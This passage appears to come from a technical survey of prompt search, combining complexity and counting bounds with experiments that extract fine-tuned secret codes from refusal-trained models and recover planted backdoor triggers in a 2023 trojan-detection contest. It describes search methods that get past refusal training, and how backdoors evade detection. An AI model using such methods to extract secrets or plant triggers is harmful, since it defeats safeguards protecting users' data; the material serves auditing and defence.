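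Combined with Corollary 1, the hypothesis gives a lower bound for prompt search on a fixed model. Feng and Stiller do not state this bound, but the derivation is short:

1. In Corollary 1, each variable of the formula takes up one binary digit of the prompt. Replace the two digits with 65,536 different tokens, each of which stands for a block of 16 digits, since $65{,}536 = 2^{16}$. The checking program unpacks the blocks before it evaluates the formula. The result is again a single fixed transformer, with a larger vocabulary.
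2. A formula with $N$ variables now needs $n = N/16$ free tokens, rounded up if necessary. Exhaustive search tries $65{,}536^n$ prompts, which is $2^N$.
3. Suppose an algorithm could solve every instance in $65{,}536^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, times a polynomial in the length of the instance. It would then solve $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps, times a polynomial, for every $k$. This contradicts the hypothesis.

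So if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can reduce the exponent of exhaustive search by a constant factor on all instances, even for this one model. For example, no algorithm can solve every instance in $|V|^{0.99n}$ steps.

The derivation also works for vocabularies whose size isn't a power of two. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.61 bits, so using 16 bits per token leaves about 0.61 bits unused. Five tokens can carry 83 bits out of a possible 83.05, and larger groups can waste even less. Token sequences that correspond to no assignment can count as "all variables false", which adds no new solutions.

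The bound still concerns prompts of unlimited length and worst-case formulas. It doesn't rule out an algorithm a million times faster than exhaustive search, because a constant factor doesn't change the exponent. It also doesn't show how long the search takes for ten-token prompts on any particular model.

### Searching without access to the weights

Bounds on the number of queries do not depend on an unproved hypothesis. Suppose exactly one of $K$ prompts works, each is equally likely to be the one, and a query reveals only whether the prompt works. A searcher who never repeats a prompt then needs $(K+1)/2$ queries on average, regardless of the order they try them in or their computing power. For two-token prompts, this is about five billion queries, or 58 days at 1,000 per second.

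If $w$ prompts work and their places in the list are random, the average falls to $(K+1)/(w+1)$. When $w$ is large, this is close to $1/q$, the average for random sampling.

Botta and colleagues construct a language model with such a secret. It writes $D$ binary digits, and the user wants an output that the model can produce and that contains an even number of 1s. The first $D-1$ digits are random. The last digit makes the total number of 1s even if the first $D-1$ digits match a secret string, and odd otherwise. The user therefore has to find the secret string, and trying a wrong one reveals only that it is wrong.

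There are $2^{D-1}$ possible secrets, and Botta and colleagues give the same number as a lower bound on the expected number of queries. That bound is about twice as high as it should be, because a user who tries the strings in random order needs about half of them on average to find the secret. The expected number of queries still doubles with every additional digit.

A real model is large enough to hide a prompt in this way. The argument requires only one possible model for each secret prompt, and any ten-token prompt can be specified in 167 bits, which even a very small network can store. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits, far too few to store an arbitrary yes or no for each of $10^{50}$ prompts. Its behaviour must therefore have some regularity, but the argument doesn't require it to be arbitrary on every prompt.

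In practice, outsiders often learn more than whether a prompt works, because they see the model's answer. Some services also report token probabilities, which may show that a prompt is getting closer to the target. Someone with the weights can avoid the query bound by studying the network, unless a one-way function or something similar protects the secret.

### Outputs that no short prompt can force

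We can prove by counting that no short prompt works for some targets. After any prompt, the probabilities of the complete outputs add up to at most 1, so at most one output can have a probability above 1/2. A set of prompts therefore cannot force more outputs than it has prompts.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ outputs of ten tokens but only about $10^{45}$ prompts of up to nine. So prompts this short can force at most about one in 100,000 of those outputs, whatever the model's weights are. Prompts of up to three tokens can force at most about one in $10^{35}$.

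Yu and colleagues state a general version as Proposition 5.6. Let $T$ be the number of ordinary tokens, $L$ the length of the output and $\alpha$ the permitted loss, and let prompts have at most $cL^d$ tokens, with $d$ between 0 and 1. For every model and query, some output of length $L$ is out of reach whenever

$$L > \left(c \log_T(T+1) + \alpha\right)^{1/(1-d)}$$

Both terms in the brackets come from the count. The factor $\log_T(T+1)$, which is almost exactly 1 for a large vocabulary, accounts for prompts shorter than the maximum length. The $\alpha$ appears because a prompt can give a probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$ to as many as $e^\alpha$ outputs.

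For example, suppose prompts may have up to $10\sqrt{L}$ tokens and the target needs a probability of at least 1/2, so $\alpha = \ln 2$. The right-hand side is then about 114. At $L = 115$, prompts may have up to 107 tokens, slightly fewer than the output. If prompts may have up to 90% of the output's length, then by Corollary 5.12 unreachable outputs exist at every length of seven tokens or more.

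A model that copies a marked passage from its prompt can produce any text that fits in its window, using a prompt only slightly longer than that text. If one prompt must serve several queries with unrelated answers, it has to contain the information in all the answers, so its length must grow with their total length. Yu and colleagues prove that, for answers up to a fixed length, a specially built transformer needs a prompt little longer than this minimum.

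They also prove a different limit for short prompts. For a given transformer and any sufficiently long answer, adding a prompt much shorter than the answer hardly changes the answer's average loss per token. A request to answer in French, for instance, mainly affects the first few words, because after that the model can predict French from the text it has already written. How long the answer must be depends on the model and may exceed its context window.

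The counting limit is less restrictive for meaningful outputs, because most ten-token sequences are gibberish. If a meaningful text had about 20 plausible choices for each token, there would be about $10^{13}$ meaningful ten-token texts. There are $10^{15}$ three-token prompts, so counting alone doesn't rule out a model in which each of these texts has a three-token prompt that forces it.

It also doesn't show whether a prompt can force one particular target. There are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ possible passwords of 16 letters and digits, but only about $10^{25}$ prompts of up to five tokens, so for any one model these prompts can force at most about one password in 4,800. But a security tester is worried about a password from the training data, and training on it may have made it one of the few that a short prompt can force.

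## What searches on actual models found and missed

When a search for a prompt fails, either no prompt produces the target or the search missed one. A complete SAT solver can distinguish these cases because it reports "unsatisfiable" only when it has ruled out every assignment. Feng and Stiller ran such a solver on 404 formulas with a limit of about a million contradictions per formula, which left 46 undecided. With a limit 300 times as high, the solver proved 44 of those unsatisfiable and left two undecided.

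A prompt search on a large model usually tests only some of the possible prompts, so it can miss one that works. The most informative experiments are therefore those where the experimenter knows independently of the search whether a working prompt exists, either from running every prompt in a small set or from planting a prompt that works. Planting a secret in a model gives weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the secret even if no prompt can make it output the secret.

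### Single-token targets

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts without knowing the answers in advance. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia text, and chose a target token for each. They then looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens to put before the passage so that the target would be the most likely next token.

The models were Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. For prompts of up to three tokens, the search added one token at a time. For longer prompts, it was gradient-guided, using the model's weights to identify promising changes.

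| Target | Share of targets reached | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token that actually comes next in the text | over 97% | all three |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | at least 85% | all three |
| A token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary | 46% | Falcon-7b |

The 97% is the least surprising result, since a trained model often already gives the actual next token a high probability. Random tokens are a harder test. When the search succeeded, the prompt's length hardly depended on how unlikely the token had been without the prompt. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary needed four prompt tokens or fewer.

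The paper at one point calls the other 54% of random targets unreachable, but the experiment shows only that the search didn't reach them. The search tested about 26,000 prompts at each of the longer prompt lengths, while Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens. Comparing the number of prompts with the number of outputs can't show that these targets are unreachable either, because there are far more prompts than one-token outputs.

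The paper also proves a condition under which no prompt of a given length can work. If the passage alone moves an attention layer's output too far from the desired direction, a few prompt tokens cannot correct it. But the condition applies to the output of a single attention layer, so it doesn't show whether the whole model can produce a particular token.

These results are weak evidence about the share of prompts that work, because the prompts came from a search instead of a random sample. Each success shows that a few minutes of computing on one or a few chips can find a working prompt for that target. Even with a high success rate on ordinary text, some targets could be very hard, either among the failures or outside the dataset.

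### Planted secrets

Feng and Stiller's 2026 experiments used longer targets and newer models. They fine-tuned open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on fictitious access codes, each linked to a project name. The main search covered models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each code had 16 characters drawn from a set of 32, so there were about $10^{24}$ possible codes and a model was very unlikely to produce the right one by chance. The fine-tuning also trained the models to refuse requests for the codes.

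An answer counted as a leak if it contained the whole code, even if the code was written in base64, a common text encoding, or had characters such as hyphens between its letters. All runs used greedy decoding and allowed answers of up to 256 tokens.

The search repeatedly altered and recombined prompts, keeping those whose answers contained the longest correct piece of the code. Feng and Stiller ran it on 423 pairs, each consisting of one secret and one fine-tuned version of a model. This is the average share of secrets that it had not recovered:

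| Prompts tried per secret | Secrets not recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 82.21% |
| 32 | 76.19% |
| 64 | 69.96% |
| 128 | 61.03% |
| 256 | 51.13% |

Each doubling of the budget recovered more additional secrets than the one before, so there is no sign that the search was close to finding everything it could. The 51% depends as much on the budget as on the models.

The result also depends on the search method. On 63 pairs that used Qwen3-8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, Feng and Stiller also ran a search in which another language model proposed the prompts. It recovered none of the secrets in 128 tries per secret. The search that recombined prompts recovered 9 of the 63 within 128 tries and 14 within 256. A tester who had run only the search with model-proposed prompts could easily have concluded that these models were safe.

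Both searches used feedback based on the secret, which an outside attacker would not have. An outsider also might not recognise a success. In a separate collection of 26,854 outputs, 11,400 contained a string that looked like one of the codes, but only 6,426 contained the right code. In the rest of those 11,400, the models had made up the code or confused it with another.

### Running all 4,096 prompts

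To find out what a limited search misses, Feng and Stiller ran all 4,096 of the four-part prompts described earlier for each of 48 fine-tuned pairs. The four parts set the user's role, the request, the output format and the circumstances. The pairs cover every combination of two models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), three levels of refusal training and eight secrets.

When they ran the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt. None of the 16 control pairs leaked, as expected, because those models had not been fine-tuned on the codes.

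The levels of refusal training are cumulative. Level 2 covers direct requests for the code and questions about its attributes, level 3 adds requests for an encoded version, and level 4 adds harmless questions on related subjects. The last column gives the average chance that a random sample of 256 prompts contains no leak, for the pairs that do leak:

| Model | Level | Pairs that leak, out of 8 | Leaking prompts, out of 32,768 | Chance that 256 prompts miss every leak |
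| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 5 | 217 | 35.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 2 | 46 | 35.80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 8 | 1,084 | 28.08% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 7 | 997 | 47.85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 8 | 141 | 52.76% |

Qwen3-32B had far fewer leaking prompts at refusal training level 4 than at level 2, but all eight secrets still leaked. A sample of 256 prompts was therefore more likely to miss the leaks at level 4. This comparison doesn't establish a general effect of refusal training, because each level had only one training run and the number of leaks didn't fall steadily for Qwen3-8B.

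The number of leaking prompts also varied between secrets. Among the 30 pairs that leaked, it ranged from 1 to 722 out of 4,096 (0.02% to 18%). Half of these pairs had 11 or fewer, and four had exactly one.

### How often a sample misses every leak

If $w$ of the 4,096 prompts leak, the chance that 256 different prompts chosen at random include none of them is

$$\binom{4096-w}{256} \Big/ \binom{4096}{256}$$

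With one leaking prompt, this is simply the chance that the prompt is among the 3,840 left out, which is 3,840/4,096, or 93.75%. With ten, all ten have to be among those left out:

$$\frac{3840}{4096} \times \frac{3839}{4095} \times \cdots \times \frac{3831}{4087} \approx 0.524$$

So even with ten leaking prompts, the sample is slightly more likely to miss them all than to find one.

| Leaking prompts | Chance that 256 prompts miss them all | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
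| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93.75% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 63.6% | 1,426 |
| 10 | 52.4% | 1,060 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 569 |

If an auditor tested 256 random prompts for each of the 30 leaking pairs, the chance of missing every leak in a pair would average 41.06%. The auditor would therefore expect to find no leak in about 12 pairs. Most of these misses would come from the 13 pairs with at most seven leaking prompts.

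Feng and Stiller also tried a selection rule that favoured prompts that shared parts with ones that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection. But it still missed every leak in about 43% of the pairs, no better than random selection. The rule is much better at finding further leaks than the first one, because until a prompt leaks, there are no leaking prompts to compare others with.

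Thirty pairs went through both the adaptive search and the complete check. The search failed on 15 of them, but in the complete check 10 of those 15 leaked on at least one of the 4,096 prompts, so the search had missed a prompt that worked. The other five leaked on none of the 4,096, though a prompt outside that set might still work.

The 18 pairs without a leak are also ambiguous, because Feng and Stiller did not separately measure whether those models retained the secret codes. The models may have successfully refused to reveal the codes, or may never have learned them well enough to repeat them.

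The measured shares apply only to this set of prompts. People wrote its parts to ask for the codes, so the share of leaking prompts among all possible token sequences could be very different. The experiment also can't show how search time grows in the worst case, since the set never exceeds 4,096 prompts.

### Prompts that leak only sometimes

Even with greedy decoding, the same prompt can give different outputs depending on how the program runs the model. Feng and Stiller ran the complete check both in batches of eight prompts and one prompt at a time:

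| | Batches of eight | One at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking prompts in the 48 pairs | 2,489 | 2,485 |
| Pairs with at least one leak | 31 | 30 |

The two checks found nearly equal totals but disagreed on 342 of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in at least one of them. Of those 342, 173 leaked only in a batch and 169 only when run alone. When Feng and Stiller repeated the one-at-a-time check in the same order on the same hardware, every output was identical.

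They did not isolate the cause, but rounding is a likely explanation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two tokens have almost equal logits, that small difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token is then chosen after a different text. A prompt with a very small logit margin may therefore be a witness in one setting and not in another.

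The pair that changed from leaking to safe had a single leaking prompt in the batched check and none in the one-at-a-time check. The adaptive search also recovered that pair's secret. An auditor who had run only the one-at-a-time check would have seen 4,096 negative results for a model that can leak the secret. That check was correct for the prompts and settings it covered, but other prompts or other ways of running the model may give different results.

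### Recovering a planted trigger

A defender who knows what output a backdoor is meant to produce could search for the planted trigger phrase or for any prompt with the same effect. A 2023 contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference measured success at both searches. NeurIPS announced the contest in *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and results.

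The organisers fine-tuned Pythia language models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model had 100 target texts, with ten planted triggers for each text. Participants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on an A100 chip. *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, a participant's account, confirms that participants had to identify the exact planted triggers as well as produce the target behaviour.

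The contest scored entries from 0 to 1 on two measures. The first, called recall, is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the closest prompt submitted for its target. The second is how closely the model's outputs match the targets when it is given the submitted prompts. Both use BLEU, a standard measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share.

| Method | Similarity to the planted triggers | Match with the targets |
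| --- | --- | --- |
| Three baseline methods | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.030 to 0.056 |
| A published search method | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| The winning team's version of that method | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences resembling the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not reported |

The winning team's prompts produced the targets almost perfectly but were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a later account of the contest, puts the random score at 0.14 and the best result 0.027 above it. That result is within the range that Maloyan and colleagues give for random sentences. The later account also suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but presents this as an untested hypothesis.

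The results also show that a failed search can be weak evidence that no working prompt exists. The search method in the table almost never produced the targets in one version but almost always did in another. Most participants eventually scored close to 1 for matching the targets, and even simple evolutionary searches without access to the weights could find working prompts.

The planted triggers were hard to identify because many other prompts had the same effect. Teams submitted 20 prompts for each target, and nearly all of the winning team's prompts worked, although the organisers had planted only ten. In the development phase, the planted triggers weren't local optima, so a search for the highest target probability would move away from a planted trigger even if it started there. The organisers partly fixed this in the final-phase models, but Maloyan and colleagues report that the triggers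 still weren't consistently local optima.

Even a perfect method for the prompt search problem would not identify the planted trigger, because the target probability doesn't distinguish it from other prompts that work. This matters to an investigator who wants to know which phrase the attacker intended to use, but not to a tester who only wants to know whether the model can produce the target. Blocking the prompts that a search finds could also leave the planted trigger working.

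Some structure in the models did help the searchers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) won one of the contest's tracks and described their experience in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Maloyan and colleagues credit them with discovering that a known trigger for one target was a good place to start searching for another target's trigger, even if the two seemed unrelated. A defender who knows none of the triggers could not use this shortcut.

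*MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a similar contest for models that write computer code. Participants practised on a model with five known pairs of triggers and targets, and then received models with tens of pairs for which they knew only the targets. They could submit triggers of at most ten tokens. The organisers again gave separate scores for similarity to the planted triggers and for success in producing the malicious code.

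*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for detecting planted triggers from the probabilities of the tokens that follow them. Some triggers had only a weak effect on these probabilities, while some harmless texts led to continuations with very high probability. A strict threshold therefore missed triggers, and a loose one flagged harmless texts.

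In the 2023 contest, searches with limited computing power found prompts that produced the target texts, so either working prompts were common enough or the models gave enough guidance to find them. The contest didn't measure what share of all prompts worked, and the organisers had trained the models to produce the targets. Because the triggers came from ordinary fine-tuning, the near-perfect success in producing the targets isn't evidence about cryptographic backdoors like those of Draguns and colleagues.
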